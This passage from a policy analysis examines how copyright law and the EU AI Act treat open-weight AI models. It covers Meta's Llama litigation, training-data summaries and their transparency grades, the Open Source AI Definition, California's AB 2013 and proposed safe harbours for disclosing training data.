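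The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* asked Chhabria to infer harm as the *Hachette* court had, and he refused. The *Hachette* court only had to assume that some readers would take a free book over one they had to buy. To find harm from Llama, Chhabria would have had to assume that people could and would use it to write competing books, that readers would buy these instead of the plaintiffs' books in particular, and that training on copyrighted works had made Llama meaningfully better at writing them.

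Under *Hachette*, therefore, a noncommercial purpose can win the purpose factor, as a developer with no commercial interest might hope, but it cannot excuse a free product that readers use in place of the original. Free distribution has succeeded where the public had a much stronger claim to the material than it has to a novel. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington held that a non-profit could post industry standards online for free once governments had written them into law.

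### Does open release excuse uploading?

Meta's most explicit appeal to openness came in 2026, in the part of the case that Chhabria had left undecided. That part concerns Meta's use of BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to get books from the shadow libraries. A BitTorrent user downloads small pieces of a file from many other people's computers and, by default, sends pieces back to others. Copying a book and distributing it infringe separate rights, so Chhabria's ruling on the copying did not settle whether Meta had unlawfully distributed pirated books while downloading them. A Meta engineer had written a script to prevent uploading after a download finished, but apparently not during the download.

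In February 2026, Meta argued in a written answer to the authors' questions that any such uploading was also fair use. In a passage quoted by Copyhype, a copyright blog that argues the rights holders' side, Meta said its use had "substantial noncommercial, nonprofit, and educational (including research) purposes" and that its "investment and open release" was contributing to the US economy and American leadership in AI.

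Most of Meta's defence is about the technology. TorrentFreak's *Uploading Pirated Books via BitTorrent Qualifies as Fair Use, Meta Argues* (2026) reports that Meta called the sharing "part-and-parcel" of downloading books for a transformative purpose. Meta also argued that Anna's Archive, one of the shadow libraries, offered its collections in bulk only through torrents. Chhabria had written that the uploading needed separate treatment unless, perhaps, Meta could not have acquired the books without it, and Meta's argument is aimed at that exception. He had added that the exception did not appear to apply because users could change the default settings.

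Meta's defence is narrower than some headlines suggested. In a letter to the judge, Meta's lawyer said it was mainly a response to the authors' claim that they could recover damages without proving that anyone had received their books (Hartnett, 2026).

The authors' lawyers told the judge that Meta had raised the defence after the deadline for gathering evidence, and that the case law allows no fair use defence for file sharing between individual users. Hartnett answered that Meta had announced the defence in December 2025. In *Meta Proposes Expanding Fair Use to Excuse its Commercial-Scale Piracy*, the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argues that uploading made the downloads faster but was never necessary. The group also asks whether stealing the computers would be fair use if anything that helps to train a model is.

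Open release adds little to Meta's case here. A closed developer that used BitTorrent could make the same argument about necessity, and releasing a model later does not change what other BitTorrent users received. Uploading also gives strangers pieces of the copy, and Chhabria had quoted an earlier appeals ruling that a valuable public service is easier to justify when it comes "without allowing public access to the copy".

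Whether Meta had to upload is a factual question that other rights holders are pursuing in related cases. Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* describes how three publishing businesses tried to find out whether Meta's rivals had used BitTorrent without uploading. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson refused to make OpenAI and Anthropic answer, because an expert could test the software directly. In September he ordered Meta to give the *Kadrey* plaintiffs the logs of commands typed on the servers it used for torrenting. In October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026), he ordered Meta to identify the people who chose to download or torrent the books and to explain how it acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that it had since deleted.

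The next main hearing, on motions that could decide the claims without a trial, is still set for 25 February 2027. Among the related cases, the one brought by the publisher Entrepreneur Media is due to be tried first, and its trial has moved from 24 May to 3 May, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026). If Entrepreneur Media settles, another of the related cases will take that date.

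### Who pays for the crawling?

Copyhype responds to claims by Meta, Google and Anthropic that their models serve the public. It argues that a judge who counts a model's benefits should also count the harm training does to the institutions that supplied the text. Its main example is Wikipedia. Citing The New York Times, it reports that bots linked to AI training now make up nearly a third of the site's most bandwidth-intensive traffic. The figure for all crawlers is 65%. Human page views of the English edition fell by 8% in a year as people read AI summaries instead. In a 2025 survey of 66 open-access research repositories, more than 90% reported AI bots copying their content, and roughly two-thirds of those had suffered disruptions.

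Copyhype's point is hard to sustain as a legal argument because the market factor counts sales lost to a substitute, and server bills are not lost sales. Lost readers come closer, but Wikipedia has no sales to lose. These harms are more likely to count when a developer asks for credit for benefits to the whole economy, as Meta did, because a judge who considers those benefits has less reason to ignore losses on the other side.

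### The Justice Department and the OpenAI case

The US government has since urged a court to find that training is fair use, which would help every developer. The Justice Department made the argument on 1 September 2026, in the cases that authors and The New York Times brought against OpenAI, by filing a statement of interest, which lets the government state its view in a private lawsuit. Albanese (2026), in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*, reports that the Department called Chhabria's dilution theory "deeply flawed" and warned that licensing costs would leave the largest companies with an "oligopoly" on training. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, reports that the Department also cited national security, and that a spokesperson for the Times accused the administration of siding with a few trillion-dollar companies.

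The warning about oligopoly resembles Zuckerberg's case for open models, but the Department made it in support of OpenAI and Microsoft. Its argument covers training by any developer, whether or not the weights are released. It may still matter more to open-weight developers than special credit for free release would. If judges reject the market dilution theory, cheap output from downloadable models will count against a developer only where it copies protected passages.

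The copyright scholar Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, broadly agrees with the Department. He argues that copyright protects expression and does not protect authors from competition. He also stresses that Judge Chhabria's discussion of dilution was not needed to decide *Kadrey*, so other judges need not follow it. He thinks licensing works for some concentrated collections but cannot cover the trillions of tokens that leading models need. The Department took no position on whether a licensing system was feasible, even though it warned about what licences would do to competition.

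The filing does not bind the judge. Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, report that the filing surprised the Copyright Office, whose report had treated dilution as a real harm. They also note that the Department did not extend its argument to all model output.

Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan has yet to decide the OpenAI copyright case. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 6 November he accepted 56 amicus briefs, which are submissions from people and groups outside the case. OpenAI's supporters include the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge, both digital rights groups, and the American Library Association. Publishers, record companies and actors' and writers' unions back the other side, and the Wikimedia Foundation supported neither. Hendrix describes a dispute over whether models learn from works or produce competing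 products without a licence. Neither account centres on free weights, and OpenAI earns its money mainly from hosted models, so Stein could decide the case without mentioning free weights.

A decision on Llama itself would be more informative. Publishers and authors brought a new suit against Meta in May 2026, and Albanese reports that it centres on market dilution. The plaintiffs know from *Kadrey* which evidence was missing, and they are suing over a model that people can run without paying Meta for each page it generates.

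## Does the EU AI Act ask less of open models?

Lawyers in the American cases could argue about free release before a judge, but European legislators settled part of the question in advance. The EU AI Act exempts the developers of some open models from two documentation duties. They must still meet the two duties that deal most directly with training data, which are to have a policy for following copyright law and to publish a summary of what they trained on.

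These duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name. The European Commission counts both free downloads and paid access as offers, and it includes providers based outside the EU. As a guide, it treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and the model can generate language, or images or video from text.

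The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it reads the Act, though they bind neither developers nor courts. They give a formula for estimating the total for many language models:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A model with 2.7 billion weights, the size of the largest Olmicro, reaches the threshold after training on about six trillion tokens. The Commission chose this threshold after a public consultation, having decided that the models below it, which universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, were not typical of what the Act should cover. A small university model therefore usually falls outside these duties because of its size, whether or not the university publishes the weights.

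### Four duties, two of them waived

The current text of the law, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, lists four duties for every provider:

- (a) Technical documentation. The provider keeps an up-to-date file on the model, how it trained and tested it, and the results. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, and national authorities can ask for the file.
- (b) Information for downstream developers. Companies that build the model into their products must get enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations under the Act.
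- (c) A copyright policy. The provider needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to find and respect opt-outs using state-of-the-art technology.
- (d) A public training summary. The provider publishes a "sufficiently detailed" account of the training content on an official template.

Article 53(2) exempts providers of some open models from having to supply technical documentation and information for downstream developers. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Under the same conditions, Article 54 exempts providers outside the EU from having to appoint a representative inside it.

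Every provider still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. According to *Recital 104*, one of the numbered explanations at the front of the Act, this is because open release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information on the data set" or on how the developer followed copyright law while using it.

Zuckerberg's argument is about what the public gains from open models. The legislators also cited research, innovation and economic growth as reasons for the waiver, but they decided which duties to lift on the narrower question of what outsiders can learn from the published files. Anyone can examine the weights and the architecture, so a provider who publishes them has less left to document. The weights do not reveal the training data in the same way, so the provider still has to describe it.

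### The waived documents also describe data

The exemption for open-source providers does not fully follow the legislators' own reasoning. According to the European Commission, the technical documentation covers the data used for training, testing and validation, and the information for downstream developers covers the type of data, where it came from and how the provider selected and cleaned it. An open-source provider can omit both descriptions of the data, although publishing the weights reveals none of this information.

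Suppose a hospital wants to build a tool to summarise medical notes. If it uses a closed model, the Act entitles it to information about the provenance of the training data. If it downloads an open-source model, it is entitled only to the public summary, which the provider writes for a general audience. The hospital may well need the fuller account more with the open-source model, because it will run the model itself and has no supplier to ask.

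The AI Office is better placed than the hospital because it can demand information from any provider, and open-source providers are not exempt from the duty to cooperate with it. But a provider that kept no records during training may have little to hand over.

### How a release loses the waiver

Many models that developers call open would not qualify. In its guidelines, the European Commission lists licence terms that rule a model out:

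- limits to research or non-commercial use
- a ban on passing the model on
- a requirement to seek a further licence once a product has more than a certain number of users
- a requirement to buy a separate licence for particular commercial uses.

Llama's threshold of 700 million monthly users is the kind of term the Commission meant to exclude, and the commercial limits on Muse Spark Open would probably disqualify it too. A licence may still require credit to the developer, or require derived models to carry the same terms (share-alike).

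The Commission lets a licence restrict use only by forbidding applications that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The ban must also be proportionate and not single out particular groups of users. A ban on designing nerve agents plainly qualifies, but a ban on "harmful content" may not, so developers will have to guess which bans are allowed.

Monetising the model also ends the waiver, and the Commission defines monetisation broadly. It includes charging for commercial use while academic use is free, requiring people to buy support to get the model, and hosting the model only on the provider's own site, where users pay or see advertisements. A provider can still sell optional support, plug-ins or a premium version of the model if the free version remains usable without them. Sales between microenterprises, the smallest class of business, do not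 count as monetisation.

The Commission considers only what the person downloading the model has to give in return, so a large company can use an open model in its own paid products, profit considerably, and keep the waiver. The U.S. Copyright Office does consider whether the company uses the model in its own paid products.

If people must supply personal data to get a model, the Commission treats this like a charge, unless the provider uses the data strictly for the model's security and makes no financial gain from it. Apertus could lose the waiver under this rule because its developers ask for an email address. They do not appear to profit from the addresses, so the outcome would depend on whether the Commission accepted the collection as a security measure. It would be strange if Apertus, one of the most open models in the world, lost the waiver while a developer that disclosed nothing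 about its data beyond the summary could keep it.

The waiver also ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. The provider must then meet all four duties and also test the model, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

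The larger Apertus model, with 70 billion weights and 17 trillion training tokens, took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations by the Commission's formula, or 70% of the limit. Training on another seven trillion tokens would have put it over the limit. Post-training and generating synthetic training data that the provider keeps private also count towards the total. A developer who wants to rival the best closed models will very probably pass the limit, so the waiver is most useful to developers of mid-sized models.

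A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold. In the same notification, it can argue that the model is less capable than expected for its training compute. The Apertus team, which acknowledges that fully open models trail the best open-weight ones, would have a reasonable case. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties stop applying when it informs the provider.

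### Four hypothetical releases

The table applies these rules to four invented models. Each developer publishes the weights, the architecture and usage information, and trains the model with more than 10²³ operations. Only the last model's training exceeds 10²⁵ operations.

| Release | Technical documentation and information for downstream developers | Copyright policy and public training summary | Reason |
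|---|---|---|---|
| Free download under Apache 2.0 | Waived | Required | The licence allows access, use, modification and distribution, and nobody pays. |
| Free download under a licence that forbids use in advertising | Required | Required | The ban limits the field of use without guarding against a serious risk to safety or rights. |
| Apache 2.0 licence, but only customers with a paid support contract can get the files | Required | Required | Compulsory support counts as monetisation. |
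| Free download under Apache 2.0, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Required, along with the systemic-risk duties | Required | The Act presumes systemic risk, and the waiver does not apply to such models. |

If the second licence forbade the design of biological weapons instead of advertising, the developer would probably keep the waiver. The third developer could regain it by making the support contract optional. Neither change would affect the copyright policy or summary requirements.

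### What the summary and the copyright policy involve

The provider uses the template for the training summary to describe the public and private datasets it used, content scraped from websites, data from its own users and synthetic data. It also describes how it processed the data, including how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. For scraped content, the provider lists the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken from them. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

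The European Commission's *EU explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* makes some allowance for a provider's size but none for open release. Its stated purpose is to help copyright holders enforce their rights and to make it easier for people to exercise their rights over personal data. Both groups need the same information about an open model as about a closed one.

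Most providers can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for their copyright policy. The Code is a voluntary set of commitments that the Commission has approved as a way of showing compliance. Signatories to its copyright chapter write and maintain a policy and give rights holders a contact for complaints. When they crawl the web, they take only content they can lawfully access, without getting round paywalls, and avoid sites that European courts or authorities have found to infringe copyright persistently.

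Signatories must also follow robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that crawlers should not visit, and other suitable machine-readable opt-outs. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025) describes a consultation on which protocols providers should have to recognise. The legal exception that opt-outs depend on is also unsettled. In July, the European Commission (2026) told the European Parliament that the EU's Court of Justice had not yet ruled on it.

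The Code treats open-source developers differently in one respect. To reduce the risk that a model will produce infringing copies, signatories fit technical safeguards and forbid infringing uses in their terms. An open-source provider can warn against those uses in the model's documentation instead of forbidding them. This lets it avoid a licence restriction that might disqualify it from the waiver, but it also means that people who download the model are only warned against infringement, while customers of a hosted model are bound by contract.

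A provider that does not sign the Code has to show by other means that it complies with the Act, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more questions from the AI Office. This applies to providers of both open and closed models.

American providers cannot assume that fair use is enough in Europe. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) points to recital 106, under which the copyright duty applies wherever the training took place. A company that trained a model in California, where the law has no equivalent of the European opt-out, would then still need a policy for respecting opt-outs before offering the weights to Europeans. But a recital cannot create a duty on its own, and copyright law normally applies only within a country's borders, so a provider could contest this.

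The original developer's summary of training data matters especially for an open model, because developers who adapt the model rarely have to write one. Under the Commission's guidelines, a downstream developer becomes a provider only if its changes take more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. For the larger Apertus, that would be over 2 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. A downstream developer that passes this threshold has to describe only the data it added, so if the original developer publishes no summary, nobody else has to describe the original data.

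### The case for a wider waiver

Supporters of open models can reasonably argue that the remaining duties weigh too heavily on small developers. A non-profit group that gives its model away has no revenue to pay for lawyers, yet the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even with low turnover, the group could be fined up to €15 million, although the Commission can impose less.

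The copyright policy is also hard to apply. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a summary of its submission to a Commission consultation in October, says that opt-outs have no agreed standard and that it is difficult to find out whether a work is under copyright. A large company can hire people to deal with this, while a university group may have to guess.

These are mainly arguments about size and money, and an exemption for open release would be a poor way to answer them because it would cover Meta as well as the university group. The available evidence also gives little support to the idea that cost keeps developers from disclosing their data. In *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, Bertuzzi (2026) reports that an AI Office official said in March that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, while larger ones were hesitant to share information, including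 through the summary. The official was not comparing open providers with closed ones, but the larger companies can certainly afford to complete the summary.

Creative Commons wants a shared standard and an EU registry for opt-outs, broader permission to mine works for public-interest research, and practical help in applying the summary template. Its requests do not include a waiver of the summary. A registry would lower costs for every provider and help small ones most.

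Developers of fully open models have a stronger argument for exemption from the training-data summary. Recital 104 justifies requiring the summary for open models on the ground that releasing a model does not necessarily reveal its data. That reason largely disappears when a developer has published the data or enough information to rebuild it, so a legislator could waive the summary with little loss of transparency.

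But a photographer who wants to know whether a developer used her website can check a list of domains in a few minutes, while she cannot easily search 17 trillion tokens. The waiver would leave her worse off and save the developer a modest amount of work, since the developer of a fully open model already has the records needed to produce the list. The developer would also still need a copyright policy, because publishing a dataset shows which works it copied but not that it was allowed to copy them.

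### The case against any waiver

Critics can also argue that the existing waiver exempts too much, starting with information about data provenance. A hospital that downloads a model needs this information as much as one that rents access. Someone could reply that the hospital can choose a better-documented model, and that volunteers would stop releasing models if they had to write manuals for every user. That reply works better for evaluation results and integration guides, which other people can produce by testing the weights, than for data provenance, which only the developer can document.

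Another objection is that the waiver rewards a choice of licence. A company can publish weights under Apache 2.0, withhold every dataset and keep the waiver, but it loses the waiver if it licenses the weights only for research, even if it publishes all its data. The rule makes sense as a way to encourage models that people can freely use and adapt, which the legislators wanted, but it is a poor way to reward openness about data.

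The Commission's powers also work less well on open models. It can order a provider to recall a model from the market, but a recall cannot remove copies people have already downloaded. If anything, this is a reason for complete documentation before release, when a mistake in the data can still be fixed for everybody.

Legislators could meet these objections by keeping the waiver for what people can learn by examining the model and removing it only for the origin and selection of the training data. That would fit the reason given in recital 104 better than the present text does. Open-source providers would have somewhat more work, mostly writing down decisions they had to make anyway.

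### Enforcement since August 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the AI Act in July, did not change the open-source waiver. The European Commission's copy of the Act, consolidated to 27 July 2026, marks passages that the Omnibus added or changed, and Article 53, which contains the waiver, has no such mark. The changes listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) include later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, new prohibited uses and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office.

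Providers have owed the four duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish anyone for neglecting them until 2 August 2026. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission announced that the AI Office had begun to enforce the rules for general-purpose models and repeated that all providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary.

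Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. His firm represents AI providers in the EU, and he had found the AI Office very cooperative during the first year. He now thinks it expects providers to have prepared their documents and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

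More than 30 AI companies had to explain how they follow EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had approached developers who had not published the training summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine if it ignores that too. Virkkunen did not name the companies, so it is unclear how many release weights.

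People whose work went into a model have a limited role in this process. The Commission has opened one channel for downstream developers to report the provider of a model they build on, and another for whistleblowers who work with providers. The Commission describes its general complaint tool as covering providers of AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. A novelist who finds that an open-weight model has no summary could write to the AI Office, but she lacks the formal right of complaint that the Act gives downstream developers.

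Providers of models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They do not have to retrain a model or make it unlearn material if they cannot undo what they did, if information about the data is missing, or if retrieving it would be disproportionately difficult. They must disclose and justify such gaps in the copyright policy and the summary. The later deadline applies to Llama 3, released in 2024, but not to GPT-OSS, whose weights OpenAI published on 5 August 2025.

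## How much do open releases disclose about their data?

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz could find only five of the training summaries that EU law requires (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). By December, their research group at Trinity College Dublin, the AI Accountability Lab, had found 80 and listed another 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none. The threat of fines has probably helped. But a summary can contain very little information, and whether a developer releases its weights is a poor guide to how much it discloses about its data.

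### Apertus 1.5, the fullest account

*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a technical report published almost three months after the release of Apertus 1.5, lists the datasets used and gives each text collection's share of each stage of pre-training. One collection of educational web pages, for example, supplied 47.5% of the text in the first two stages. A public spreadsheet records the version and licence of every dataset. The team leaves most of the data with its original publishers, but others can rebuild the training set by downloading the listed versions and running the team's published cleaning code.

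Apertus loses 8% of its English data and 4% of the rest by honouring website owners' opt-outs, according to slides by Schlag (2026), one of the project's leaders. These figures are useful because supporters of looser rules for open models rarely estimate what developers lose under the present ones. The lost pages may well be better than average, though, since newspapers and publishers have the most reason to opt out.

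The documents also show where the opt-out filter fails. In the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the list of opt-outs dates from January 2025, while the newest training data dates from April 2026. A newspaper that opted out through its robots.txt file in the summer of 2025 would apparently still be in the data. Image data was harder to filter. For MINT-1T, a large collection of web pages with their pictures, the team had robots.txt records for only a small part of the websites. Keeping only those sites would have discarded about 96% of the collection, so the team removed the sites it knew had opted out, about 2%, and kept the rest. Some other image collections no longer record which web page a picture came from, and the team noted that it could not filter these by website.

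Licences raise a similar problem. The team accepts only permissively licensed datasets, but a collection's licence does not necessarily cover its contents. One of the image sets, 12 million pictures selected from the LAION collection, carries an MIT licence, and a speech dataset made from audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos carries Apache 2.0. Whoever assembled these collections could license their own work, but usually not the photographs or podcasts. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025), a collection of openly licensed German text, excludes datasets of this type for that reason.

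The public summary has gaps too. It confirms that crawlers collected some of the data but lists no domains, so a photographer cannot check it for her own website. The domains may be missing because the web text came from collections that others had crawled. The summary also lists one speech dataset's licence as partly share-alike, without saying whether the team, which excludes share-alike material, dropped that part. Schlag's slides from May say that Apertus complies with the AI Act's duties for model providers, but Xu and colleagues "make no claim about their legal sufficiency".

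An outsider can find all these faults because the team published so much. Nobody could draw up a comparable list for most other models.

### Grades for open and closed models

Blankvoort and colleagues designed a test of 242 questions for grading the summaries. The transparency grade depends on whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness grade depends on whether people can find it and understand it well enough to act. The AI Accountability Lab now uses the test to grade each new summary from A+ to F.

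| Model | Weights public? | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | Yes, and the data | B+ | A+ |
| Adobe Firefly | No | C+ | B+ |
| Google Gemma 4 | Yes | C+ | C |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | No | C+ | D+ |
| Meta Muse Glimmer | Yes | C | D+ |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.1 | No | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Yes | D+ | D+ |

DeepSeek-V4, one of the leading open-weight models, got a lower transparency grade than the closed GPT-6 Astra. Meta's Muse Glimmer got the same two grades as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Small European developers such as Pleias, OpenLLM France and the Swiss AI Initiative got the highest grades, while most of the large companies got Cs and Ds whether or not they release weights. The graders can compare a summary with other documents but cannot inspect the data behind it. The Lab's list of missing summaries is preliminary, and Moonshot and Alibaba, two of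 the best-known open-weight developers, appear on neither that list nor the graded one.

A broader measure gives similar results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, 20 of which cover where a company got its training data, how it processed the data and what the data contains. The average score was about 40, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. This December 2025 edition is the latest but is already dated, since it covers models such as Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

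Wan and colleagues found that developers of open models tended to score higher than developers of closed ones, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for that difference. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and AI21 Labs scored 66. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much more widely used, averaged 30, compared with about 35 for the eight companies with closed flagship models. Meta has published weights throughout the Index's existence, yet it went from first in 2023 to last in 2025 among the six companies that every edition scored. Its score fell from 60 to 31 in the final year, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, though the Index changed its criteria between those two scores.

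A developer's type of customer predicts how much it discloses better than whether it releases weights. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned around five times as many points as the rest on the indicators for data, computing and other inputs. Unlike people who download a free model, business customers can refuse to sign until the seller explains where the data came from.

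Even a company that discloses a lot may not disclose it in the form the law requires. IBM filed its own report with the Index, but the AI Accountability Lab could not find an EU summary for four of IBM's newer Granite models.

### Information about the data, or the data itself?

If releasing weights does not lead developers to disclose their training data, perhaps a model should not be called "open source" without that disclosure. The Open Source Initiative took roughly that view in its Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024. The definition requires a developer to release the weights, the code and "data information", which means enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must describe all the training data, including any it cannot share, and tell people where they can find or buy the rest, but it does not have to publish the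 data.

Free-software advocates objected that this leaves out the most important ingredient, the data itself. In ordinary software, source code is the form in which a programmer reads and changes a program. A model's behaviour comes largely from its data, so people who have only a description of the data cannot properly study the model or rebuild it. No one can test whether a rebuilt model is "substantially equivalent" if part of the data is missing. Defenders replied that most people change a model by training the weights further, which doesn't require the original data. They added that if the definition had required the data, a model trained on patient records could never have qualified, however carefully its developer documented it.

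A post on the Initiative's discussion forum, *Training data access*, raises a different objection to requiring the data. Suppose two developers train on the same Flickr photographs. The first publishes them with the model and ignores any claims the photographers may have. The second withholds them, believing that training on them is fair use but that publishing them might infringe copyright. A definition that required the data would call only the first developer's model open, rewarding that developer for taking more risk with other people's work.

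Gienapp and colleagues are blunter, writing that republishing web data in a training dataset without consent infringes copyright and privacy. That is probably too sweeping, since whether it does depends on the country and the material, but the legal risk is real.

One option is to train only on text that anyone may republish. *The German Commons* contains about 155 billion tokens, less than 1% of the training data for the larger Apertus 1.5 model. Nearly half of it is news, mainly from historical newspapers, so a model trained on it alone would learn more about Germany under the Kaiser than about Germany today. The largest openly licensed collections that Gienapp and colleagues mention hold around two trillion tokens, only an eighth of the Apertus total.

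Apertus takes a middle course, publishing the code that processes its data and directions for obtaining that data. This comes close to what the Open Source Initiative asks for and avoids republishing most of the data. But directions go out of date. Many image datasets consist only of web addresses, and Xu and colleagues found that some of these no longer worked. Size is also an obstacle, since MINT-1T alone took up about 700 terabytes before filtering.

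Most developers disclose less than even the Initiative's compromise requires. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the Initiative requires. Apertus is presumably not among the sixteen, since Mozilla's introduction praises its Swiss team for releasing the data. The ten criteria Mozilla prints beside this result come from the Initiative's older definition for software, which does not mention training data, so even organisations that care about the term "open source" can confuse the two definitions.

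### Lawsuits over named datasets

A developer that names its datasets may give evidence to people who want to sue it. In February 2023, Meta's paper on the first Llama models listed Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books taken from a pirate site, among its sources. When writers sued Meta that July in *Kadrey*, they quoted the paper. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published eleven days after the suit was filed, described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The lawsuit came too late to explain the change, but companies had already begun to see the risk.

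Books3 was also part of The Pile and RedPajama, two large collections built so that people outside the big companies could train language models. Several developers disclosed that they had used one or the other. In March 2024, authors sued Nvidia over its NeMo Megatron models and Databricks over the MPT models of its subsidiary MosaicML. In the autumn of 2025, other authors sued Apple over OpenELM and Salesforce over XGen. In all four cases, the developer had published the weights, and the authors relied on what it had written about its data.

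Authors have also sued OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their leading models closed, so it would be wrong to conclude that publishing weights attracts lawsuits. Staying silent about training data doesn't protect a company for long once a case is under way. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a ruling that let rights holders inspect OpenAI's training data. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled its case with authors for $1.5 billion.

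Openness may have made these four companies easier to sue. The authors were complaining about pirated books, not about papers, and a novelist who learns from a paper that a company used her book has received what advocates of disclosure want for her. But if two companies used the same books, she will find it much easier to sue the one that admitted it. That disadvantage comes from being open about data, so an open-weight developer that names no datasets avoids it as easily as a closed one does. It affects developers of open models more only because they are more likely to write detailed papers.

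### California's AB 2013

A law requiring all developers to disclose their training data would remove the advantage of withholding that information. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The summary covers the data's sources, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted, licensed, personal or synthetic material. The law applies to both free and paid systems and does not exempt open models. Its exceptions cover systems with particular purposes, such as those used only for security or for operating aircraft.

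Shen and colleagues describe how legislators weakened the requirement after industry objections, changing "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" and exact figures to ranges. The resulting disclosures contain little detail. OpenAI posted a short document that groups its data into broad types, such as publicly available data and data from partners. Google issued one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube, in which it concedes that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". Anthropic gave the most detail of the three. A novelist could not learn from any of these documents whether a company had used her book. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech.

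The law names no agency to enforce it, so California's attorney general would probably have to use the state's unfair competition law. That law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, while an author can win up to $150,000 in statutory damages for one wilfully infringed work. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer with something to hide may rationally prefer to break the disclosure law. Private plaintiffs can also sue under the unfair competition law, but they must show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure, and an author's losses usually come from the copying.

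### Would a safe harbour help?

Legislators could also reduce the legal risk of disclosure with a safe harbour, a rule that shields people from some liability if they meet certain conditions. A broad version, under which a developer owed nothing for any work it had listed, would be bad for authors. A company could copy a pirate library, publish the catalogue and keep the profits. The catalogue would show a novelist that her book had been copied, but its publication would also end her claim.

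The case for a narrower version is stronger. The developer would still owe ordinary damages, but it would avoid the higher award for wilful infringement if it had published a complete list before anyone sued, had not knowingly used pirated copies, and left works out of later models on request. Most of the protection would go to developers who made honest mistakes about what a collection contained, such as a university team using a dataset that someone else had assembled and labelled as free to use.

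Even so, ordinary statutory damages in the United States start at $750 per work. If the owners of all the books in Books3 could claim that minimum, the total would be nearly $150 million. Many could not, because they generally need to have registered the copyright in time, but even a fraction of that sum would end a university project while barely affecting Apple. A safe harbour meant to protect small open developers would also need a cap on damages tied to the developer's income.

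Protection should depend on whether a developer discloses its training data, not on whether it releases the weights. Otherwise DeepSeek and Meta would be protected despite disclosing little about their data, while a closed developer that published a full, searchable list would not. The protection also should not extend to personal data, because a woman who wrote about her illness on a forum is no better off when a developer discloses that it copied the forum.

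### What disclosure cannot do

A safe harbour would work only if somebody could check the list. Shen and colleagues compare data disclosure to nutrition labels, as its advocates often do, and describe three fallacies in the policies so far.

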